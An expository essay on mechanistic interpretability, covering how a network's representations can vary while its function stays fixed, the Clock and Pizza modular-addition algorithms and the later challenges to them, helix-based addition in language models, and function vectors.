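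Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible training error, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. They distinguished four nested or overlapping classes of solution.

| Class | What the network minimises besides training error | Does the training data fix the similarity matrix? |
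|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares solutions | The size of the overall map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | The size of the hidden activations plus that of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | The size of W₁ plus that of W₂ | Yes |

General and least-squares solutions allow nearly arbitrary hidden layers. In one demonstration, a network learned where each of 16 items belongs in a hierarchy of categories such as plants and animals. Braun and colleagues found weights that solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden vectors, plotted as points, traced the outline of an elephant. In the minimum-norm classes, the hidden layer can still rotate or reflect, but the similarity matrix is fixed, and in the representation-norm class it mirrors the hierarchy.

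In the adding network, given enough training examples, either minimum-norm condition leads to a hidden layer that carries only the total, along a single direction. The condition therefore determines that the first layer does the adding, but it doesn't determine which direction carries the total.

Noise can impose such a condition, depending on where it enters the network. When Braun and colleagues added random noise to the inputs, the expected error depended only on the overall input-output map, so input noise can't favour one hidden layer over another. In both versions of the adding network, for example, an error of 0.1 in the first input raises the output by 0.1.

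The effect of noise in the weights depends on the representation. An error in a second-layer weight affects the output in proportion to the activation it multiplies, and an error in a first-layer weight affects it in proportion to the second-layer weight that follows. With the noise suitably scaled, the expected error grows with the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared second-layer weights. For the input (3, 4), this sum is 25 + 2 = 27 before the change of basis and 65 + 1 = 66 after it. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimize the expected error, so requiring robustness to weight noise removes all the freedom except rotation and reflection. Requiring good performance on new data does not restrict the representation in this way.

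This freedom undermines two common ways of comparing networks. Braun and colleagues took networks on random walks among solutions to a task and tried to predict one hidden layer from another by linear regression. The accuracy of the prediction depended mainly on which classes the two solutions belonged to, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function. They also trained a linear decoder on the hidden layer at the start of a walk. The decoder soon stopped working, although the network's output on the task hadn't changed.

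### Wider networks with ReLU

Networks with nonlinearities have no comparable complete description, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small random weights. Its similarity matrix grouped the images by digit. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. Every training image kept its predicted label, but the output scores that determine the labels could change.

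A stricter test used changes that leave the output exactly the same. One can rescale neurons, add neurons with arbitrary input weights and zero output weights, or copy a neuron and halve the output weights of both copies. One can also change the weights on input directions that never vary in the data, though this preserves the output only on inputs like those in training. Braun and colleagues found that such changes to the digit network could make its similarity matrix reflect the changes instead of the task.

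Braun and colleagues also added noise to digit networks trained from eight random starts and to altered versions of them. The results resembled those for linear networks. Noise in the weights hurt the rescaled and enlarged networks more than the originals, though copied neurons were less affected because their errors partly averaged out. An unused neuron has no effect on the answer while its output weight is exactly zero, but it does once noise makes that weight nonzero. Noise in the inputs hurt only the networks whose weights from unused input directions had been altered.

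In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) gave a general theory that covers these changes in networks with one hidden layer. They proved that a broad class of function-preserving weight changes, and their reversals, affect the hidden layer only by adding, copying or rescaling features.

Their main example is exclusive-or. Training from random starts produced six different networks with two ReLU neurons each, in two families whose similarity matrices were almost uncorrelated. A simple pair shows how this can happen. The network used so far maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same hidden point. The alternative

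y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

keeps those inputs apart and maps (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the same point. Both networks solve exclusive-or, but they are different functions. At (2, 2), outside the table, the original gives −2 and the alternative gives 0.

The hidden layer can also change while the output stays the same at every possible input. For example, adding a neuron, ReLU(10x1), with an output weight of zero doesn't affect the original network's output. But the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which had identical hidden activations, are now 10 units apart in the hidden layer.

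No later step uses the extra neuron, so it isn't a represented variable, and adding it could be considered padding. A stronger example is a network with two copies of the neuron, whose output weights are 1 and −1. A later step uses both copies, but their contributions cancel. Setting one copy to zero at (1, 0) changes the output by 10, so a researcher who tested neurons one at a time would conclude that each matters.

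How much the representation can change while the function stays the same depends on the network's width. Theiss and colleagues studied comparisons between a network's similarity matrix and a reference, such as recordings from a brain. If the inputs are sufficiently independent, a wide enough ReLU network can come arbitrarily close to a perfect match or a perfect mismatch with any reference, whatever function it computes. A small set of images with many pixels usually meets this condition. For P images, the network needs at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum required to compute the function, or 44 extra neurons for 10 images.

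Some features survive all of these changes. As a function of real numbers, the output of the original exclusive-or network bends along the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1. With one hidden layer, only a neuron that switches on at such a line can produce the bend. Theiss and colleagues proved that every network reachable by their changes keeps at least one neuron for each of these essential features, though the neuron may be rescaled or reversed so that it switches on from the other side. The function therefore determines part of the hidden layer, while the remaining neurons and the scale of all the neurons can vary. The proof covers only the kinds of changes they catalogued, and deeper networks may allow others.

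### Equal roles, unequal sizes

These results show what is possible, but ordinary training might still produce hidden layers that reflect the function faithfully. The experiments with an easy and a hard property in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) suggest that it doesn't always do so. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Both properties had the same role by design, each determining one output, yet the easy one explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

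The variance explained by the easy property kept growing long after the network had mastered it, most strikingly while the network was improving at the hard one. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap between the two but didn't close it. Because a hard property can be computed in many ways, Lampinen and colleagues also tried counting the variance explained by all 16 patterns of the four relevant entries. This alone also left a large gap. With both adjustments the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard property explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

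Other causes had even less to do with the computation. Properties present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that output several properties in sequence, earlier ones tended to explain more variance.

The small signal for the hard property was no less effective. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average hidden vectors for inputs with and without a property, and added multiples of it to the activations. They could flip the answer for either property without affecting the answer for the other, and the hard property required a much smaller addition. The size of a variable's signal therefore affects how easily a disturbance changes the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the network relies on that variable.

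The direction of the bias varies with training and architecture. Networks fully trained with Adam, a widely used training method, and moderate dropout (switching off random neurons during training) slightly favoured the hard property. On images of coloured, textured shapes, one kind of vision network represented colour most strongly. Another kind, whose layers add to a running total, as a transformer's do, favoured shape, although colour was still easier to learn.

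### Computing on disguised values

A change of basis is one case of a general recipe. Suppose an operation f turns a value h into f(h). Replace every value with a disguised version φ(h), where φ is any reversible function, and replace the operation with one that undoes the disguise, applies f and disguises the result:

g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹.

The re-encoded machine performs the same calculation, step for step. φ was the matrix A in the linear network and the exponential in the machine that stored x as 2^x, where addition became multiplication.

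Following the recipe literally hides nothing, because the machine recovers h in the middle of each step. Homomorphic encryption works because the machine can perform g directly, without decrypting. Lampinen and colleagues note that such schemes can carry out any algebraic circuit, a calculation built from additions and multiplications. In a later version of their paper, they call the result a "total dissociation" between representational geometry and computation.

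Fodor and Pylyshyn require a representation of "P and Q" to have a part for P. An encrypted conjunction need not have a recognisable part for P, but the machine can still derive an encrypted P from any encrypted conjunction. Lampinen and colleagues consider this compositional in function but not in form, and they doubt that inspecting a system's representations would always show whether it works this way.

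Each layer of a neural network multiplies by a matrix and applies a fixed nonlinearity, so a disguise adds no computation only if g has that form too. A ReLU layer of fixed width therefore allows only reordering and positive rescaling, while the residual stream allows any rotation. Rotation is a weak disguise because it preserves every length and angle, but *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) builds on it to protect the activations of language models. The paper proves that a suitably altered transformer block turns a rotated input into a rotated version of the original output.

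### What training leaves free

Those who read variables off activations can reply that networks are not normally trained to produce arbitrary representations. Real networks contain nonlinearities, train under noise and often have sparse features, and these conditions might in practice remove most of the freedom to change the representation while keeping the function the same.

Nonlinearities fix the neuron axes but not the scale along them. Large trained networks also usually have more neurons than they need, which allows many changes to the representation that preserve the function but aren't possible in a minimal network.

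Noise in the weights, or training with a similar preference for small weights, can limit how freely the representation varies while the function stays the same. Theiss and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, choosing the network with the smallest weights removes the inessential features and gives each essential one a weight that matches its contribution to the function. All six of their exclusive-or networks meet the conditions, and for each one the resulting similarity matrix is the same at any width. The digit network that Braun and colleagues trained from small initial weights also developed a hidden layer organised by digit. These results are good evidence that some training methods remove much of this freedom, but they may not apply to other methods.

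Sparsity can also select a basis. Suppose the adding network rarely receives two nonzero inputs at once and training penalizes large activations. For the input (0, 4), the original hidden layer is (0, 4), with a total size of 4. Multiplying by A gives (4, 4), with a total of 8, and rotating by 45 degrees gives a total of about 5.7. The penalty is therefore smallest in the original axes. But ordinary training doesn't usually penalize activations. The penalty more often comes from a sparse autoencoder, where it selects the researcher's description of the network without changing the network.

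Training can also favor particular axes for reasons unrelated to the function. Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer of their model had extremely large values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. If features pointed in random directions, their values would be spread over many coordinates. Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm didn't remove the outliers. They then trained a model with a separate fixed random rotation on each read from the stream and each write to it. The outliers in the stream disappeared and the model performed as well as the ordinary one, so transformers don't need special axes in the stream.

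Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient (the direction and rate at which the error changes). If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), Adam's first step moves both by the same amount, along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated to line up with the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0), and Adam steps along it, which is the direction (3, 4) in the old axes. Plain gradient descent steps along (3, 4) in both cases. A follow-up on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the outliers in a 12-million-parameter model and found no privileged basis when a form of plain gradient descent replaced Adam.

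The choice of axes can change what a network learns. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that began as the same function, with the internal coordinates of each attention head rotated in one of them. The pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the matrices that determine where their heads attend differed by 56%. Singh also found that Adam lacks gradient descent's tendency towards simpler, low-rank solutions when the weights start near zero. Anyone arguing that training tends to produce economical hidden layers therefore has to specify the training method.

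Separately trained networks do often develop representations similar to one another's and to those in brains. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that efficient computation and the process of learning may narrow the range of representations, or that the easiest features may dominate all the systems and make them look more alike than they are. Another proposal is that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Theiss and colleagues reply that this need not limit the choice for networks with spare neurons, because developers tend to build larger networks for harder tasks.

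## Can the same representation go with different operations?

Even if separately trained networks all developed the same representations, they could still compute with them in different ways. In the converse of a change of basis, a variable would keep its values while the operation that produces them varied. The variable h2 in the exclusive-or network, which logicians would call AND, is a small example. Like its own formula and the product x1 × x2, the minimum of the two inputs gives the right value whenever the inputs are 0 or 1:

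| x1 | x2 | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | x1 × x2 | min(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The last row matters because activations inside a trained network are rarely exactly 0 or 1, and researchers often scale them up or down in experiments. With both inputs at 0.5, h1 is 1, so the network's output, h1 − 2h2, is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on which formula computes h2.

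The three formulas are different procedures, even though they compute the same function when the inputs are only ever 0 or 1. One adds and clips, one multiplies, and one compares the inputs and keeps the smaller. A ReLU layer needs one neuron to add and clip, and it can produce the minimum of two non-negative inputs with two neurons, as ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2). It can't multiply exactly over a range of inputs, because sums of ReLUs are made of flat pieces and a product is curved. So matching outputs don't guarantee a matching mechanism, which is also a concern for transcoders.

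But AND is a single made-up variable. Researchers have tested, mostly on addition, whether training produces networks that share a representation but use different operations.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. When small networks learn this task, they often place the numbers around a circle. The number a gets the coordinates

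(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 360° × k/p,

p is the modulus and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. On an ordinary clock p is 12 and k is 1, so each hour takes up 30 degrees. Measuring from 12 o'clock, 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1).

The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds the angles. 300 + 90 is 390, which is 30 degrees past a full turn, and 30 degrees is 1 o'clock. A network has coordinates rather than angles, so it would have to use the identities

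cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

For 10 and 3, the identities give 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees. The network then scores each candidate answer c by how closely its direction matches this point, and 1 scores highest. Every term in the identities multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention could compute these products, since it multiplies activations by activations.

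*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative, the Pizza algorithm, that starts from the same circle and needs no products. It averages the two vectors. For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which has length 0.26 and an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, which is again 1 o'clock.

Doubling the angle is necessary because the average of two directions points halfway between them. Doubling also gives the same result for averages that point in opposite directions. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1 modulo 12, but their average has length 0.71 and points at 195 degrees, on the opposite side of the circle. Twice 195 is 390 degrees, which is the same angle as 30 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, and the regions closest to these lines look like slices of pizza.

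A ReLU layer can double an angle approximately. The example circuit that Zhong and colleagues give uses four absolute values, each of which takes two ReLU neurons. Those eight neurons read along directions 45 degrees apart, and each writes along a direction at twice its reading angle. For 10 + 3, only four of them are active:

| Reads along | Activation | Writes along |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.25 | 0° |
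| 45° | 0.22 | 90° |
| 90° | 0.07 | 180° |
| 315° | 0.13 | 270° |

The contributions add up to (0.18, 0.09), which has an angle of about 27 degrees, so the nearest hour is 1. Sixteen neurons spaced 22.5 degrees apart would give 30.3 degrees.

Pizza fails for opposite numbers. The vectors for 9 and 3 cancel, so their average is the centre of the circle, which has no angle to double. The average of 8 and 2 is the same point, although 9 + 3 is 12 and 8 + 2 is 10. More generally, Pizza's score for an answer c is

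|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

while Clock's score is the second factor alone. The first factor is the length of the average, so Pizza becomes less decisive as the two numbers approach opposite points. A network can reduce the problem by using several circles with different values of k, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

### The evidence for two algorithms

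Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs and testing on the rest. They compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they held constant, so that it could only add the two numbers' vectors, not multiply them. Both learned the task perfectly, and both placed the numbers on circles.

Zhong and colleagues then measured how nudging the vector for a or b changes the score for an answer. Under Pizza, only the sum of the two vectors matters, so both nudges have the same effect. Under Clock, the effect of nudging a depends on where b is. The average similarity between the two effects, which they call gradient symmetricity, was 99.37% in the constant-attention network and 33.36% in the ordinary one.

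Another measure, distance irrelevance, is the variation in the network's score for the correct answer among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the variation among all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference largely determines the score, as expected if the network uses Pizza, and can approach 1 if the score depends little on the difference. The constant-attention network had a distance irrelevance of 0.17, and the ordinary one had 0.85.

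Next they reduced each network's embeddings to one circle at a time. In the constant-attention network, accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the numbers, as expected if opposite numbers cancel. In the ordinary network, accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The constant-attention network's overall accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. The ordinary network got everything right with three. With single circles isolated, Pizza's formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for Clock's formula.

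The type of attention didn't fully determine the result. Zhong and colleagues trained a series of transformers with attention partway between constant and ordinary. Those nearer to constant attention scored as Pizza and those nearer to ordinary attention as Clock, and wider networks needed more of the ordinary kind before they switched. After several attempts, the researchers also obtained a very wide network with fully ordinary attention that scored as Pizza. Another ordinary network showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared. (Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.)

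On this account, two networks start from the same representation of a and b and give the same answers, but perform different operations in between. Their representations match only for the inputs and the answer. After the attention layer, the Clock network should hold a point on the circle at the angle of the sum, whereas the Pizza network should hold a point inside the circle at half that angle or in the opposite direction. Similarly, the two ways of adding 37 and 58 start and end with the same numbers but have different intermediate values.

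### How the neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues tried every input to check that the MLP layer doubles the angle, which shows that it does but not how. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained the mechanism for networks with constant attention. Its main network has 512 neurons, most of which respond almost entirely to one circle. Among neurons for the same circle, each neuron's writing angle is almost exactly twice its reading angle, and the reading angles are spread roughly evenly. The eight-neuron example therefore has the same design as the real network but far fewer neurons.

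With infinitely many evenly spaced neurons, the sum of their contributions becomes an integral. Leaving out the factor for the length of the average, and writing s for the half-sum w(a + b)/2, Yip and colleagues found that

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full turn. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve, so the layer carries out what mathematicians call numerical integration. In the main network, the sum over actual neurons differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. The researchers repeated the analysis on 150 more networks and found the same pattern in most of them.

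They also found that, across all the circles together, Clock's formula fitted the scores of this supposed Pizza network better than Pizza's did, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. This is a problem for identifying an algorithm from its outputs. The better fit came from a small secondary signal in each neuron, at twice the frequency of its main signal, which supports the correct answer just where Pizza is weak.

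A second circle, with 60 degrees per hour, illustrates the correction on the 12-hour clock. On this circle, 9 and 3 are both at 180 degrees, so their average is no longer zero. The opposite direction is 0 degrees, which is 12 o'clock on the original circle and the correct answer. The same steps for 8 and 2 give 300 degrees, or 10 o'clock. With this correction, Pizza's scores depend much less on the difference between the numbers and resemble Clock's, although the neurons still take averages as input.

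Explained variance also distinguishes poorly between the two formulas. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a test on artificial scores that followed either Clock or Pizza exactly. Functions suited to each algorithm explained 81% of the variance in the other's scores. The 75% that Zhong and colleagues found for the wrong formula is therefore unsurprising.

### One algorithm after all?

In 2025 a group based mainly at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal challenged the whole contrast. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked at what individual neurons compute before ReLU in MLPs and transformers of one to four layers. In the first layer of every architecture, including the supposed Clock networks, most neurons closely fitted the formula

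cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are fixed angles. This is a function of a plus a function of b. It contains no products, so attention in the Clock networks had not done the multiplication that Clock requires.

McCracken and colleagues proposed that all these networks follow an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders when divided by several factors, provided that no two factors share a divisor greater than 1. For example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the hour must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the hour must be 1, 5 or 9, and only 1 is on both lists.

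A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use, so each circle in a network gives less precise information about the answer. Its neurons respond to a group of numbers that are neighbours on that circle, and a few circles together identify the answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in their trained networks closely matched this prediction.

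Networks that share an algorithm in this sense may still perform different operations. McCracken and colleagues describe the shared algorithm as a template, like a graph search method that one programmer writes with a linked list and another with a queue. They say that Pizza and Clock circuits could be different ways of filling in the template.

In the group's later paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) plotted the joint activity of all the neurons for one circle, before ReLU, for every pair of numbers. In both kinds of transformer, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc. Pizza predicts this shape because averages of points on a circle fall inside it, whereas Clock predicts points on the circle's edge. The comparison included two models trained by Zhong and colleagues,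 one of each type.

The two angles φ and φ′ explain this. If they are equal, the neuron reads a and b along the same direction, so it responds only to the sum of their vectors. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that a group of such neurons forms a disc, while a group with unrelated angles forms a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. They found that across hundreds of trained networks, the angles were mostly equal or nearly equal in transformers with either kind of attention, and concluded that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

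A different representation did appear in an MLP that received the vectors for a and b side by side instead of added together. Its first layer formed a torus. This MLP had high distance irrelevance and low gradient symmetricity, as Clock networks do, although it had no attention with which to multiply. The two measures therefore seem to detect whether neurons respond to a and b along different directions, not whether the network multiplies.

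### What remains of the example

One can build two networks that take the same points on a circle as input, one that adds them with the Clock algorithm and one that uses the Pizza algorithm. A circular representation of numbers therefore doesn't determine how a network adds them, whichever algorithm training happens to produce.

The claim that training produces both methods has much less support than it did in 2023. The disc in the original Clock model is direct evidence against Clock's main step, in which attention produces the angle sum. The evidence for Clock consisted largely of patterns in outputs and gradients that other mechanisms can also produce.

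The two kinds of transformer do differ somewhat, however. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the distributions of gradient symmetricity for constant and ordinary attention were still far apart, even though neither measure could classify every network. They also found that some neurons in the ordinary transformers combined the usual sum with a smaller term depending directly on a + b, which requires a product. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity in these networks. It does a little of the multiplication, and the MLP does most of it. The difference now looks like one of degree, and these mixed neurons may partly explain why the ordinary network could handle opposite numbers when Zhong and colleagues left it a single circle.

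Products may also matter more in other architectures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a network that receives pictures of two numbers, a and b, and generates a picture of their modular sum. Its attention layer had separate terms for a and b, and the product terms were already present in the MLP before the nonlinearity.

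Not all researchers have adopted the revised account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still treats Clock as the established mechanism of the small transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) presents Clock and Pizza as proof that several algorithms can solve one task, though it also mentions the attempt to unify them. The 2025 results give good reason to doubt that either Clock or Pizza correctly describes what these particular networks do.

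### Addition in language models

Large language models learn to add from ordinary text, without being trained specifically on numbers arranged in a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

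They found that the models represent a number *a* by its size and its positions on four circles, where the positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so they call the structure a generalised helix. Specifying it takes nine values, one for size and two for each circle. The circle of period 2 distinguishes odd from even, and the circle of period 10 gives the last digit.

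To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activations for that number with a helix fitted to the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations. A fit that used powers of the first number (a, a², a³ and so on), with as many values as the helix, raised it by only 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as whole-number division, so the model probably represents more about numbers than the helix captures.

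Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the text. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use these to build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. The researchers concluded that the models use the Clock algorithm, but acknowledged that they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and only hypothesised that it uses the trigonometric identities. Their evidence supports a claim about the representations before and after the operation much better than a claim about the operation itself, because a helix for a + b would look the same whether the model had multiplied coordinates, doubled the angle of an average or stored many small rules.

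Other researchers favour something like the last possibility. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, each carried out by particular neurons, rather than a definite algorithm. The two groups studied the same three models. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that treat a number such as 347 as a single token. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models can converge on similar number representations while differing fundamentally in their functional structure, so similar representations do not guarantee similar computation.

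The helix and heuristics accounts may describe the same neurons at different scales. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that do most of that layer's addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period.

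Many of these neurons look like heuristics when examined individually. One is active when an even number plus an odd number makes an odd answer, and another when two even numbers make an even one. Removing only these two shifted the model's predictions towards neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. But the neurons also work as a group to carry out a calculation on a circle, so what looks like a heuristic in one neuron can be one term in a trigonometric sum. When the model is asked what time it will be four hours after 18:00, each neuron of period 5 adds a vector, and together these vectors point in the direction for 22 on the circle of period 5. The groups for periods 2, 10 and 20 do the same on their own circles.

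The form of Llama's MLP neurons also makes products easy to compute. Each neuron reads its input along two directions and multiplies the two readings, after applying a nonlinearity to one of them. On questions about times, weekdays and months, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one direction mainly for the starting point and the other mainly for the number of steps. One such neuron's first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second is high when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. Clock needs this kind of product, which a single ReLU layer doesn't provide. On plain sums, though, every neuron mixed both numbers in both readings, so addition doesn't require the two numbers to be read separately.

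### A circle that the addition doesn't use

Months are a clearer case where someone could infer the wrong operation from the representation. Llama-3.1-8B represents the twelve months on a circle, as it does the days of the week. Feucht and colleagues found that when the model computes the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons and the same circles of period 2, 5 and 10 as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February. Someone who knew the results on modular addition would expect it to move halfway round the circle of months.

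To show this, they used a training procedure to find the directions in the residual stream that carry the result, then copied the activations along those directions from the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months. The model tended to answer "February". When they instead copied from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Month questions with the same answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, gave different numbers, so the model had computed the total and not just the month.

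This also separated two sources of error. The model often fails on questions such as which month is twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied its activations from month questions it had answered incorrectly into ordinary sums, the model produced the right total in 63% of cases. In those cases it had added correctly but then failed to convert the total into a month.

The timing fits this account. The starting month and the number of steps are both available just before the MLP in layer 18, and the result is available just after it. But at the position where the model gives its answer, the researchers could not reliably find the circle of months until layers 22 to 25. The circle is present at the word "August" throughout, so a researcher who looked only there would describe the representation correctly but misunderstand how the model adds.

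Strictly, the addition in layer 18 acts on number-like variables that the model derives from the months, so the circle of months and the base-10 addition don't involve the same variables. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and didn't trace how it converts the total back into a month.

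## Can a network carry an operation as data?

An activation can determine which operation a network performs, as well as supplying a value to work on. A small extension of the exclusive-or network shows how. It has a third input, s, and a third hidden neuron:

- h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + s − 2)
- y = h1 − h2 − h3

When s is 0, h3 is 0 for every pair of inputs, so the output is h1 − h2, which is inclusive-or. When s is 1, h3 equals h2, so the output is h1 − 2h2, which is exclusive-or. Switching between the two functions required changing a weight in the original network, but here it requires changing only an activation.

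We could also describe this network as computing one fixed function of three inputs, with s as ordinary data. Both descriptions are correct, for the same reason that partial evaluation can move a stored number into a program's code. But s plays a distinctive role because it changes how the output depends on x1 and x2. Researchers have found activations in language models that play a similar role.

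### Vectors that select a task

Given the text "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", a capable language model usually continues with an opposite of "dark". Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from examples in its prompt. The weights don't change, so the activations must carry information about the task to the point where the model answers.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted that information from attention heads. They gave GPT-J many prompts with examples of one task and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the example answers to make the task hard to infer, and ran these prompts with one head's output replaced by its average from the unshuffled prompts. They ranked the heads by how much this replacement raised the probability of the correct answer across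 many tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads.

The researchers then added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model. Average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms and English-to-French translation, rose sharply:

| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
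|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Question alone | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Question alone | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with various words for x, the antonym vector raised the rate of correct antonyms from 0.3% to 67.7%.

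Adding a vector shifts the residual stream by a fixed amount, but no fixed shift can turn every word into its opposite. If adding d took "hot" to "cold" and "cold" to "hot", adding it twice would return "hot" to "hot", so d would have to be zero. Later layers must therefore do most of the computation that produces the opposite. Consistent with this, the vector has much less effect when the researchers add it in a late layer. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a procedure without performing it. They compare the vector to a function reference, a value that a program can store and later use to call a function.

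A simpler explanation is that the vector just promotes the right kind of answer. When the vector for naming capitals is converted directly into scores for words, it does favour "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test this, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that favoured the same 100 words to the same degree. The new vector for capitals reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original, but the new antonym vector reached only 4.8%, compared with 48.2%. Promoting likely answers therefore explains a good part of the effect for capitals and very little of it for antonyms.

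Function vectors can sometimes be added and subtracted to make new ones. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for naming the first item's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the combined vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country in 60% of cases, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples of the task and 15% with a vector extracted from those examples. The same method failed for translating the last word into French, where GPT-J scored 6% with the combined vector and 45% with ten examples.

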